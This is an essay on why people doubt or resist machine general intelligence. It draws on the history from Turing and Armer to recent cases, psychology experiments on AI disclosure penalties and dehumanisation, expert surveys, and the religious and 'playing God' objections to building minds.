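Paul Armer's essay *Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines*, in the 1963 collection *Computers and Thought*, examined why so many people denied that machines could think. Armer, who led computing research at the RAND Corporation, argued that they did so partly because they treated thinking as all-or-nothing. He preferred to see intelligence as a range with many dimensions, so that a machine could be ahead of people on one dimension and far behind on another. He said he wanted to improve the climate for research on artificial intelligence. Because he was a supporter trying to win over the public, his account of his opponents' attitudes calls for as much caution as their accounts of his attitudes.

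The best-known attack of the time was Mortimer Taube's *Computers and Common Sense: The Myth of Thinking Machines* (1961). Taube argued that machines can only follow formal rules and that human meaning does not reduce to them. He concluded that projects such as machine translation were hopeless. He also complained that researchers wrote about what computers might do one day as if they were already doing it.

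Taube had trained as a librarian, and librarians might see a machine that understood documents as a threat. But he had also founded a company that sold new systems for indexing and finding documents, so he could expect to profit from better machines. His position therefore doesn't predict whether he would believe in machine intelligence. In 1966 a committee advising the American government supported his complaint about translation. It reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and about twice as expensive as human translation, and most of the funding stopped. Taube had judged the programs he knew correctly, but he was wrong to claim that no program could ever do better.

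### Whether the AI effect is evasion

Pamela McCorduck, who interviewed many of the field's founders for her history *Machines Who Think* (1979), noticed that whenever a computer did something new, such as playing good draughts, many critics replied that it was not really thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler similarly said that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. This pattern, known as the AI effect, looks like what wounded pride would produce.

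Dropping a test can be the right response when a machine passes it. Before calculators, quick arithmetic was a fair sign of intelligence, because people who are quick at arithmetic tend to do well at other mental tasks too. A calculator is quick at arithmetic but can do nothing else. People who stopped treating arithmetic as a sign of intelligence in machines, or chess after Deep Blue, were right to do so, and could still treat both as signs of intelligence in people.

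A critic who dismisses a machine's ability only because we know how the machine does it is harder to defend. Turing had met this reaction by 1950. He wrote that people are unimpressed when you describe a method by which a machine could do something it supposedly can't, because they think the method is "really rather base". No machine could satisfy such a critic, since every machine works by some mechanical method.

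We can ask critics what the machine still lacks and whether they would accept one that had it. A critic who said in 1997 that Deep Blue could not learn a second game had identified a real gap, which later programs closed. The same critic could then fairly ask for a machine that could hold a conversation, provided they eventually admitted how much machines had improved.

McCorduck's chorus of critics is made up of many people, who may hold different standards. Suppose one critic thinks chess is the mark of intelligence, another thinks it is translation, and a third thinks it is poetry. When a machine wins at chess, the first may concede while the other two repeat what they have always said. The critics as a group then seem to have changed their standard, although the only one who changed their mind is the one who conceded. To show that a critic changed standards to avoid conceding, a historian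 needs that person's statements from before and after the machine's success.

AI researchers did some of the renaming themselves. When funding collapsed in the late 1980s, many began to call their work machine learning or knowledge-based systems because the name "artificial intelligence" put sponsors off. They avoided the term to protect their own standing, and the public then used the results without thinking of them as AI.

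Kasparov is a better example of the influence of pride, because we have his words from before and after he changed his mind. When he lost to Deep Blue in 1997, he hinted that a human player had secretly helped it. Twenty years later, after reviewing the games with modern chess programs, he said he respected Deep Blue's builders more and thought less of his own play. His status probably affected his first reaction, but it did not stop him from eventually changing his mind.

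### Clinicians and formulas

The longest-running dispute of this kind concerns predictions that need no intelligent machine. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about forecasts such as whether a patient will respond to treatment or a prisoner on parole will commit another crime. A clinician can judge the facts of the case, or a clerk can put them into a formula based on the outcomes of earlier cases. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two methods, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the clinician.

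Clinicians mostly carried on as before. By 1996 Meehl and William Grove had collected 136 comparisons of clinicians with formulas. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in another 64, and the clinician was better in 8. Grove and Meehl listed reasons why clinicians still resisted, including fear of unemployment, a threat to their self-image and a belief that formulas dehumanise patients. But they thought the most important reason was probably poor education, since many clinicians had never learned to judge such evidence.

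The clinicians also had an argument for overruling formulas, which Meehl stated for them. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a professor is very likely to go to the cinema tonight, but you know that he has just broken his leg. You would be right to ignore the formula. The argument is sound, because no formula includes every fact that might matter. In practice, however, clinicians who are allowed to overrule a formula tend to see exceptions where there are none, and on average their changes make the predictions worse.

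This is stronger evidence than anything from Turing's time, because the question had checkable answers, the results were consistent for decades, and the people who ignored them had a professional stake in doing so. However, the threat was to a profession and not to humanity, since a formula that a clerk can work out with a pencil does not make anyone doubt that humans are special. The case shows that experts can be slow to accept an alternative to their own judgement, but it gives little support to the idea that people resist to defend humanity's special status.

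It also isn't evidence about general intelligence. People had to choose which facts went into each formula, and a formula for predicting parole violations cannot diagnose depression. Meehl practised as a psychotherapist throughout his career, so belonging to the threatened profession did not prevent him from seeing or publishing the evidence.

### Mathematicians, writers and programmers

Today's AI systems compete with people who describe their own reactions well, and recent cases show mixed motives for resisting claims of machine intelligence. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists the problems, called this a dramatic misrepresentation. GPT-5 had found solutions that other mathematicians had already published, and Bloom had listed the problems as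 open only because he did not know of those papers. The executive deleted the post.

Bloom was right, although a reader who knew only that a mathematician had belittled a machine's mathematics might have suspected wounded pride. It was the company that had prestige and money at stake. AI systems have since solved some Erdős problems that really were open, but the earlier announcement was still inaccurate.

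In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research in a project called First Proof and invited people to try AI systems on them. The mathematicians had already found the answers but kept them secret. If they had mainly wanted to protect their status, they would have had little reason to set a fair test that could embarrass them.

Writers have been more hostile. In June 2025 a group of American novelists and other authors published an open letter asking publishers to promise never to release books created by machines. They objected that companies had trained the machines on writers' work without permission or payment, and that writers and publishing staff would lose their livelihoods. They also disparaged the quality of machine writing, but their main demand makes sense only if machine-made books could sell. Their objections are to what companies and publishers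 do, and would be equally strong or weak if machines wrote as well as Tolstoy.

Some skilled programmers, by contrast, have overrated a machine that might one day replace them. In 2025 the research group METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks, with AI tools allowed or forbidden at random for each one. The developers expected the tools to make them 24 per cent faster, and afterwards thought they had been 20 per cent faster, but they had taken 19 per cent longer when using them. The tools have improved greatly since, so the slowdown is out of date, but the developers still misjudged the tools they had.

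Some people have keenly felt a loss of status and still accepted the machine's ability. Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in 2019, three years after AlphaGo beat him, saying that even if he became the best player in the world, there would be an entity he could not defeat. Hofstadter, who had spent decades doubting that such programs could think, said in a 2023 interview that recent AI systems made him feel inferior and diminished, and that some of his deepest beliefs were collapsing. If loss of status reliably led to denial, both men should have been among the last to accept what the machines could do.

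### Copernicus, Darwin and Freud

In 1917 Sigmund Freud described three blows that science had dealt to human self-love. Copernicus showed that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, Darwin showed that humans descend from animals, and psychoanalysis showed that people do not fully control their own minds. In 1967 the historian Bruce Mazlish extended this list to machines. *The Fourth Discontinuity* argued that earlier thinkers had each closed a supposed gap between humans and the rest of nature, and that people now had to give up the gap between themselves and their machines.

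Comparing machine intelligence to earlier challenges to human status explains the sense of insult in many arguments against it, which a purely technical dispute about computers would hardly provoke. Turing drew on this comparison in 1951, when he said that builders of intelligent machines would meet great opposition unless people had become more tolerant since Galileo's time. Gonçalves traces Turing's talk of rival species to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which Turing loved when he was young and which treats machines as a new species that might evolve past us.

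The comparison is much less reliable as history. Medieval Christians put hell at the centre of the universe and thought that things became more perfect towards the heavens, so they did not see the centre as a place of honour. Astronomers also had a good reason to doubt Copernicus. If the Earth moves round the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, and nobody measured such a shift until 1838. Darwin, too, faced serious scientific objections, including the physicist Lord Kelvin's calculation that the Earth was too young for natural selection to have produced the variety of living things. Kelvin was wrong because of physics that nobody yet knew.

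Freud's own theory is the most awkward item on his list of three blows. He introduced the list to explain why people rejected psychoanalysis, and his colleague Karl Abraham pointed out that he seemed to be claiming a place beside Copernicus and Darwin. Researchers accept that much mental activity is unconscious, but they have since abandoned many of Freud's particular claims, such as his account of how children develop sexually. So some of the people whom Freud thought too vain to accept his theories were right to reject them.

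Machine intelligence also differs from the first two cases because a generally intelligent machine will exist only if somebody builds one. The Earth was already moving before Copernicus wrote, and humans already had animal ancestors before Darwin wrote. The success of their theories, despite the injury to human pride, cannot show that anyone will build such a machine. Even if Mazlish is right that humans and machines lie on one continuous scale, the distance between them might still be very large.

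### Testing the pattern

Histories of resistance to machine intelligence tend to focus on the skeptics who turned out to be wrong. Kasparov's boast is famous because he lost. In 1958 the United States Navy predicted that the perceptron, an early neural network, would soon walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence, and hardly anyone remembers the critics who correctly doubted this. A fair test would start from a list of claims about machines rather than a collection of memorable quotations, gather what threatened and unthreatened experts said at the time, and see whether the threatened ones were wrong more often.

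Some sceptics also had no obvious status to protect. Ada Lovelace championed Babbage's planned computer but warned against "exaggerated ideas" about its powers, as quoted in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*. She added that people first overrate a new thing and then undervalue it in reaction. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in 1887 that every reasoning machine lacks originality and "cannot find its own problems", though he had suggested building one with electrical switches. Turing agreed that Lovelace had no evidence that the machines of her time could think for themselves, and did not accuse her of vanity.

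Supporters of machine intelligence also have status and money at stake. The Dartmouth conjecture appeared in an application for funding. Gonçalves notes that Turing's friend Robin Gandy remembered him reading passages of his 1950 paper aloud with a giggle, and said Turing meant the paper partly as "propaganda". Gonçalves argues that Turing hoped intelligent machines would humble the intellectuals who guarded their power, and would spread that power more evenly. If so, wishful thinking could have affected Turing's judgement as easily as fear affected his opponents'. Executives of AI companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars have a far larger stake than Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor of neurosurgery, had in 1949.

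The motives of people on either side don't affect whether their arguments are sound. Philosophers call accepting or rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accepted the structure because it explained their experiments, and its origin was no reason to reject it. Similarly, Jefferson's argument about brain damage was a claim about brains and computers, which anyone could check without knowing how he felt about mathematicians.

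Motives matter when we have to take someone's word. If a man selling a house says the roof is sound, his word is weak evidence that it is, but it is not evidence that the roof leaks, so a buyer has to inspect it. Suppose a hundred professors deny that machines can think, and all of them would have denied it whatever the evidence. Their agreement is then not evidence either way, and we should believe whatever we would have believed without it. Discovering their motive could remove a reason to doubt that machines will become generally intelligent, but it could not give us a reason to think they will. The same reasoning applies to a hundred company founders who say that machines will become generally intelligent.

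## Experiments and surveys on how people respond to intelligent machines

Historians have to infer people's motives from what they happened to write, but psychologists can randomly assign people to groups, give each group different information about machines, and compare their answers. If the groups are large, any clear difference in the answers probably comes from the information, because personality, occupation and earlier opinions should be about the same in each group.

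### The distinctiveness effect

In 2023 the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin published five studies, with 5,111 participants, on how news about AI affects people's ideas of human nature. According to *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), they got the idea from hearing people discuss AlphaGo's victories. The conversation tended to turn to what AI could not yet do, and Santoro and Monin wondered whether people felt their uniqueness was threatened.

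Researchers listed 20 human traits. They classed ten as shared with AI, such as using logic, communicating and recognising faces, and ten as distinctive of humans, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. To check this division, they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were on each trait. People rated humans higher on all 20, even on "doing computations", but the gap was small for the shared traits and large for the distinctive ones.

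In the main experiment, about 400 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and about 400 read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each trait was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive traits higher. Santoro and Monin had also expected them to rate the shared traits lower, but that group did not.

Three more experiments tested other explanations. One checked whether thinking of any nonhuman thing in human terms would have the same effect, and another checked whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Santoro and Monin concluded that neither explained the result. In the last experiment, mentioning that AI was advancing was enough to produce the effect.

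Santoro and Monin called their finding the "AI Effect", but "distinctiveness effect" is clearer, because "AI effect" already referred to a different pattern, in which people downgrade an ability such as logic after a machine masters it. Participants in Santoro and Monin's research considered logic as essential to being human as before.

Neither Simmons nor Santoro and Monin's summary for SPSP, an American society of psychologists, gives the size of the effect. An experiment with 400 people in each group will usually detect a difference as small as a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's ratings vary), so the effect may be small. Santoro and Monin collected their data before most people had heard of ChatGPT, and they ask whether people who now use such programs every day would respond the same way.

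The studies measured views of human nature, not beliefs about whether AGI is possible. Someone can decide that love is the most important part of being human and still expect machines to outthink us. Reading about rapid advances might even make AGI seem more likely.

The results also do not show that a feeling of threat caused the change. People who describe dogs just after reading about cats may be more likely to mention barking, because cats don't bark, even if they don't feel threatened by cats. Reading about AI could draw attention to love and humour in the same way.

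### The same work under different labels

In another kind of experiment, researchers show people the same piece of work but tell some of them that a machine made it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 such experiments, all on creative writing, with 27,491 participants.

Researchers recruited 1,440 Americans for one experiment, and 1,342 passed the attention checks. Each read one of six poems by ChatGPT, about impermanence, regret or memory. The researchers told some readers that ChatGPT had written the poem and others that a poet had. Readers who believed the poem was ChatGPT's rated it lower for quality, creativity and enjoyment. But the label accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in ratings, far less than readers' tastes and the poems themselves.

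According to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, the AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2 per cent across all 16 experiments, which would turn a score of 5 into about 4.7. An effect this small is easy to miss, and *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reported no meaningful effect for short stories.

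People rate a story lower when told that AI wrote it, and this penalty does not depend on the quality of machine writing. In one experiment, 1,572 people read stories by human authors that had won a competition. Ratings fell by 0.39 points when the researchers attributed a story to AI, and by the same amount when they attributed it to a person using AI.

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, tested AI systems as well as people. They used *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells the same dull story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. GPT-4 rewrote the story in 30 of those styles, such as Cockney or a dream. The judges, 556 people and 13 AI models, saw Queneau's version (in English translation) beside GPT-4's and chose the one that better matched the style. The table gives the share of choices that went to GPT-4's version:

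| Labels | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Human judges slightly preferred GPT-4's versions when they did not know who had written them. They chose GPT-4's versions 13.7 percentage points more often when the labels were swapped than when they were correct, and for AI judges the difference was 34.3 points. Part of the effect on people may come from Queneau's name, since the label for the human version named him as well as saying that a human wrote it.

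The penalty also appears outside literature. In *When AI Does the Work* (Milanova and Wang, 2026), 1,511 Americans and 2,117 people in the Netherlands evaluated slogans for a public health campaign. Participants found the task less meaningful when told that the slogans came from AI than when told that the same slogans came from a human professional.

### Threat, authenticity or a reasonable guess

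People could respond this way because they feel their status has been hurt, but they could also be making sensible use of limited information. Suppose a reader believes that stories by people usually deserve 5 out of 7 and stories by machines 4. One story seems like a 5 to her, but she knows her first impressions are unreliable, so she averages her impression with the rating she expects for that kind of author. She will then rate the story 5 if she thinks a person wrote it and 4.5 if she thinks a machine did. Wine buyers do the same when they consider the vineyard as well as the taste.

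If this were the whole explanation, raising people's opinion of AI should shrink the penalty. Raj and colleagues had some participants read about AI's impressive emotional or cognitive abilities before rating a story, and the penalty stayed about the same. This result counts against the explanation. It also counts against the idea that people mark machines down because they feel threatened, since a more impressive machine should be more threatening.

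In two other experiments, each with about 900 people, the researchers asked participants how much they felt that AI threatened their identity and how authentic the story seemed. Perceived authenticity could statistically account for the lower ratings, but felt threat could not. The researchers had also suspected that giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture would increase the penalty. It did in one experiment, but not in three later ones.

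This is the best available evidence on whether threat causes the penalty, and it suggests that threat is not the main cause. The evidence isn't conclusive. People may not notice or admit that they feel threatened, and readers who dislike a story for some other reason may then call it inauthentic. In some of the earlier experiments, doubts about how much effort had gone into the writing could also explain the penalty.

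Authenticity is a plausible explanation because we often value a work partly for where it came from. A love letter is worth less to us if we learn that the sender copied it from a book, even though the words are just as good. Readers may similarly value a poem about regret less if they think nobody felt the regret. They would be judging what the poem expresses, and could still think the machine was extremely clever.

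The AI models' bias toward human work is another reason not to infer wounded pride from the same preference in people. The models presumably have no status to defend, and Haverals and Martin suggest that the models absorbed the preference from human culture during training. People could have learned it from their culture too. However, threatened writers may have helped create that culture, so the models' behaviour does not rule out threat as the original cause.

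Preconceptions could also affect how people judge reasoning, which is closer to general intelligence than poetry is. Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, asked 129 students in China to score the logic of two short texts on why Chinese children lack critical thinking. An AI system made by Baidu wrote one text, and a student wrote the other. The texts were unlabelled, but about nine in ten participants correctly guessed which was the machine's. On a scale of 1 to 5, students who had just heard a half-hour lecture on logical argument gave the AI text 3.46 and the human text 3.78. Students who hadn't heard the lecture gave the AI text 3.56 and the human text 4.20.

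In a follow-up with 233 volunteers, the AI text scored an average of 3.36 and the human text 3.60. Cun and colleagues conclude that people's scores reflected their existing opinions of AI's logic. But their table of averages appears to show the reverse, with people who preferred the human text having a higher opinion of AI's logic, so either the table's labels or the conclusion may be wrong. Readers could also have preferred either text on its merits, since the AI text cited studies that do not exist, while the human text, written by a student, was livelier but poorly reasoned. Measuring the bias would require an experiment that put both labels on the same argument.

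### When machines seem to have feelings

In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) found that when a machine seems more human, people do not always defend human status by stressing how special humans are, and in some conditions they do the opposite. They showed 195 people a video of Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dancing or leaping over obstacles. They expected dancing to suggest feelings, and people who saw the dance credited the robot with more of a mind, rating it 3.29 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.81 among those who saw it leap over obstacles.

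The participants then considered three proposals that would make life worse for workers: replacing their meals with shakes, housing them in tiny capsule rooms and making them wear wristbands that track their movements. Support averaged 3.04 out of 7 among those who had seen the robot dance and 2.64 among the others.

Kim and McGill attribute this to assimilation, in which thinking about one member of a category moves our judgement of the others closer to it. Thinking about a corrupt politician, for example, can make politicians in general seem less trustworthy. Once a robot seems to have a mind, people may partly include it in the same category as humans. But they still think it has much less of a mind than a person does, so they come to see people as having less of a mind too.

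A test with 451 people supported this explanation. It used the same videos, but half of the participants also read that the robot could see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. Everyone then rated how far people in general lack human qualities such as depth and self-restraint, with higher scores meaning a more dehumanised view. Among participants who did not read the extra description, those who had seen the dance scored 3.32 and the others 2.99. Among those who read it, the dance group scored 2.83 and the others 3.16. Apparently, participants no longer grouped the robot with humans when its powers were very unlike ours, and comparing people with it made them seem more human.

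Participants' ratings of how threatening they found the robot did not explain these differences. The experiment does not contradict the distinctiveness effect, because participants in the two sets of studies answered different questions. Someone could see feelings as more essential to being human after reading about AI, yet attribute fewer feelings to other people after watching a robot dance. Whether machines raise or lower our view of humans seems to depend partly on what we think the machines are like.

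### What people will grant a machine

In *The Eternal Robot*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2020) asked 481 people, mostly students, to imagine technology that could replace any human part with a robotic part that worked equally well, or the reverse. About half began with a human and swapped 20 parts one at a time, including the legs, heart, memory and emotions. The others began with a robot and gave it human parts until no robotic parts were left.

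By the end, participants thought the former human had kept only 4 per cent of its humanness and the former robot 18 per cent of its robotness. Participants who thought the change was still incomplete were asked to explain why. Of all those who began with a robot, 34 per cent gave reasons why it was not fully human-like, while only 12 per cent of those who began with a human gave reasons why it was not fully robot-like. Humanness therefore seemed harder to gain than robotness.

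The most common reason participants gave for denying that the robot had become human-like was that it had no natural origin. Others wrote that a machine stays a machine whatever anyone changes, or that the robot had no soul. These reasons don't imply that the robot could not think, since the participants had just imagined giving it every part of a human brain. Many people seem to believe that being human depends partly on history, in the way that a coin made today is not Roman even if it is a perfect copy of a Roman one.

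People credit today's machines with very little mind. For *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), 975 Americans each rated half of a list of 14 AI systems and 12 other things, from a rock to an adult human, on scales from 0 to 100. The researchers measured agency by asking how well each thing could make plans, work towards goals and exercise self-control, and experience by asking how far it could feel pain and pleasure.

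Adult humans scored 94 for agency and 97 for experience. The AI systems scored between 22 and 39 for agency and between 5 and 17 for experience, and participants thought ChatGPT about as capable of feeling as a rock. They rated every AI system clearly below an ant for agency, even AlphaZero, which was described as playing chess and Go better than the best people.

Participants may have taken "goals" to mean goals of one's own, which an ant has and a chess program arguably does not. They ranked ants above AlphaZero, so any bias they had was in favour of living things generally, not humans specifically. The study did not measure how intelligent participants thought these systems were.

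### Surveys on whether AGI will come

Surveys come closer to measuring belief in machine general intelligence, though most are about when it will arrive rather than whether it is possible. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults how likely it was that machines would be better than the typical person at almost all economically relevant tasks by 2028. The median answer was 54 per cent. AI researchers surveyed two years earlier, under a stricter definition, had put the chance at 50 per cent by about 2061.

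If pride in being human commonly made people deny that machines could match them, the public should have been more doubtful than this figure suggests. But many people answer "about 50 per cent" when they have no idea, so the figure may reflect uncertainty more than belief.

Experts' answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about fully automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should have been much closer.

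In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely it was that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a machine would have to be better than 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was 80 per cent. If it does happen by 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) in 2047.

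The other 20 per cent combines the chance that AGI is impossible with the chances that people will decide not to build it, that it will arrive after 2100, and that it will exist but the panel will not agree that it does. An expert who gives 80 per cent must therefore think AGI is possible, and an expert who gives only 5 per cent may think so too.

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a society of AI researchers, about three-quarters of the 475 respondents thought that enlarging present-day systems was unlikely to produce AGI. People who doubt this method may still expect another to succeed, though their view is easily confused with doubt that AGI is possible at all.

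Few surveys record people's reasons, but Ullrich and colleagues asked participants whether robots could ever develop a self, and why. About 40 per cent said yes, mentioning technical progress, machines' ability to learn, or the idea that humans are biological machines themselves. The 42 per cent who said no mostly answered that machines only do what people program them to do, or that robots are just machines. Only 3 per cent of all answers mentioned the lack of a soul.

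Having a self is not the same as having general intelligence, and these mostly young and educated respondents may not represent the wider public. Their answers seem to fit Turing's explanation, that people generalise from the machines they know, better than wounded pride. But people rarely give pride as their reason for believing something, so a survey that asks for reasons could easily miss it.

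### How to test whether threat causes disbelief

None of these experiments and surveys tested whether a threat to status causes people to judge AGI impossible. An article about AI progress is not a suitable threat by itself, because it also contains evidence that machines are becoming more capable. That evidence could reasonably make readers more confident that AGI is possible, which could cancel out the effect of the threat.

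An experiment could test whether a threat to human status affects people's judgement by giving everyone the same facts about what machines can do but different predictions about the consequences. One group would read an article saying that the machines will make people less important and less respected. Another would read that people will be as important and respected as ever. A third would read that the machines might cause accidents, because fear of danger could also affect people's judgement. The researchers would then check that only the first article had made people feel their status was under threat.

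Participants would then see one definition of general intelligence and estimate the chance that a machine has it now, that any machine could ever have it, and that someone will build such a machine by 2100. In a separate question, they would say whether anyone should build one. If Turing was right that people most want to hear that humans are *necessarily* superior, the threat should especially lower their estimate of the chance that any machine could ever have general intelligence.

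The researchers could also show everyone a flawed argument that AGI is impossible and an equally flawed argument that it is inevitable. If threat distorts reasoning, threatened participants should miss the flaw in the first argument more often than the flaw in the second. This would help distinguish a real change of mind from defiance.

Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose the threat lowers the average estimate by 5 percentage points and estimates have a standard deviation of 30 points. The researchers would need about 570 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

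A further version could separate pride in being human from fear for one's job. Lawyers and nurses would each read about machines that do either legal work or nursing. If each group became more sceptical about AGI only after reading about its own work, concern for their profession would explain the result better than pride in being human.

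## The objection that building minds is playing God

People who object to intelligent machines on religious grounds may be making either of two arguments. The theological objection is that machines cannot think, because thinking belongs to the soul. The playing-God objection is that people should not try to build a thinking machine, because doing so would overstep a limit. People who raise it usually assume that the attempt could succeed, which contradicts the theological objection. Someone could consistently make both objections, since an attempt can be wrong even if it is bound to fail, as when someone tries to shoot a person with a gun they don't know is empty. But most of the harm that people fear from thinking machines would occur only if the attempt succeeded.

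Turing responded to both arguments. In his 1948 report, the second reason he listed for disbelief in machine intelligence was a religious feeling that trying to build such machines is "Promethean irreverence", after Prometheus, the Greek god who stole fire from heaven and gave it to humans. He called this objection purely emotional and thought it needed no refutation. Two years later, he argued against the theological objection.

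### Whether thinking requires a soul

Turing put the theological objection like this:

1. Thinking is a function of the immortal soul.
2. God has given a soul to every man and woman, but to no animal or machine.
3. So no animal or machine can think.

Turing accepted no part of this objection, and suspected that people liked it partly because it treats humans as superior. But he tried to answer it in theological terms. He agreed that God cannot make one equal two, but thought God must be free to give a soul to an elephant. He thought God would presumably do so only if a mutation had also given the elephant a brain good enough to serve the soul's needs. Turing thought God could likewise give a soul to a machine, and that this seems harder to accept only because we think God is less likely to consider a machine suitable.

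Turing's reply doesn't refute the second premise, because the premise is about what God has done and the reply is about what God could do. A believer can hold that God is able to give souls to machines but never does. However, this believer can no longer claim that only a human could think, and has to explain how anyone knows what God will choose to do about machines that nobody has built yet.

Another version of the objection avoids this difficulty. Thomas Aquinas, following Aristotle, held that a soul is what makes a living body a single living thing. On this view a machine is only a collection of assembled parts, so there is no single thing to have a soul. A machine with a soul would then be a contradiction, and being unable to create it would limit God's power no more than being unable to make 1 equal 2. To defend this version, a believer would have to show why a body made of cells has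 the right kind of unity and a robot that grew and repaired itself would not.

Most later writers have thought the theological objection very weak. In *God, souls, and Turing*, Bringsjord (2010) defends it and concludes that Turing's reply fails. He may be right about the reply, since it does not refute a believer who says only that God never gives souls to machines. But the objection also depends on its first premise, that thinking is a function of the soul, which Turing's reply does not address.

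The first premise is now the harder one to defend. If thinking includes proving new theorems and working out the rules of an unfamiliar game, machines already do it. Either they have souls or these kinds of thinking do not require one. Believers can avoid this choice by reserving the word "thinking" for something inward, such as conscious understanding. Christian Research Institute's *Digital Souls* similarly argues that behaviour is not our only evidence that people are conscious, because we also have introspection. That is a fair reply to anyone who infers consciousness from good conversation. But if "thinking" means something inward, the theological objection, like Searle and Block's objection to brain emulation, does not rule out machine general intelligence.

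Turing also answered the charge of irreverence, arguing that engineers who build thinking machines would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do when they have a child. In both cases, people would be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates". The comparison shows that building a mind need not usurp God's power, but it does not show that God permits it. The Catholic Church, for example, objects to *in vitro* fertilisation (IVF) even though it teaches that a child conceived this way has a soul like any other. Many Jews and Christians also believe that God told people to have children, but not that he told them to build computers.

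### What "playing God" can mean

Writers on medicine and genetics argued about the phrase "playing God" long before it became common in debates about AI. In 1970 the Methodist theologian Paul Ramsey warned that "Men ought not to play God before they learn to be men". Ten years later, leaders of the main Protestant, Jewish and Catholic organisations in the United States wrote to President Carter that genetic engineering would tempt those who wanted to play God. A presidential commission then asked theologians to explain the objection, and reported in 1982 that they mostly saw the new techniques as raising questions of responsibility, not as a power people should never have.

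The phrase has at least four meanings, and each calls for a different answer.

The objection can mean that building minds takes a power that belongs to God. An atheist cannot accept this literally, and a believer needs a way to tell which powers God has reserved. David Hume argued in an essay on suicide, published in 1777, that if God alone may decide how long people live, saving a life is as wrong as ending one, and a man who steps out of the way of a falling stone is interfering with God's plans. Many Christians regard invention as something God wants. *Science and the Limits of the Possible*, by a Protestant writer in Mere Orthodoxy, describes developing the earth as a continuation of God's creative work. Someone who agrees can still object to building minds, but has to explain why minds are different from bridges and medicines.

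Scientists sometimes invite the accusation of playing God. Word FM's *Is Science Out of Moral Control?* quotes Robert Edwards, a pioneer of IVF, saying that he had wanted to find out whether God or scientists in the laboratory were in charge. His answer was "It was us." The remark is arrogant, but that is no reason to think IVF is wrong.

**Acting beyond our knowledge.** Waytz and Young (2019), in *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science*, quote the science writer Philip Ball's definition of playing God as "assuming powers beyond our station or our ability to control". People can worry about powers we can't control without believing in God. In the best-known version of the Jewish legend of the golem, a rabbi in Prague brings a clay man to life as a servant, forgets to switch him off one Friday evening, and has to stop him as he rampages through the streets.

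If the objection to building minds is that we know too little, the right response is to wait until we know enough. In 1974, for example, leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined the DNA of different species. They met the next year at Asilomar in California, agreed on safety rules, and went back to work. A permanent ban would make sense only if there were no safe way to learn enough. Some people think there is no safe way with very capable machines, because one mistake could be too large to correct.

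One form of the objection is that building minds violates nature. John Stuart Mill observed in an essay published in 1874 that "nature" can mean everything that happens or only what happens without human action. Nobody can violate nature in the first sense, and in the second we violate it whenever we cook a meal or build a house. An atheist could still accept a more modest form of the objection. Simons (2022) recounts in *Playing God* that the philosopher Michael Sandel fears genetic engineering will erode our sense that human powers are a gift, and with it our humility and solidarity.

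Sandel's argument, which was not about computers, applies less well to them because building one does not alter any living thing. People might become less humble if they could buy any ability they wanted, or more humble if machines surpassed them at everything. Evidence could eventually confirm or refute either prediction.

"Playing God" can mean taking control of other people's fate. In the early 1960s, a hospital centre in Seattle had too few kidney machines for the patients who would die without them. A committee of seven, mostly laypeople, chose who would be treated, considering factors such as income and churchgoing. Critics called it the "God committee". They objected to its power over other people's lives, and an atheist could share that objection completely. In 1972 Congress agreed to pay for treatment for nearly everyone who needed it, which removed most of the need to choose.

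The same objection applies to a company that builds a machine able to transform or endanger everyone's life without asking them. Laws, outside inspectors and public consent could partly answer it. The objection might also apply to how people treat the machine. Parents create children without their consent, but they can't choose everything a child will want, and the law limits what they may do to the child. The owner of a machine could rewrite its desires, copy it or delete it. Doing so could wrong the machine only if it can feel or has moral worth for some other reason, and intelligence alone does not establish either.

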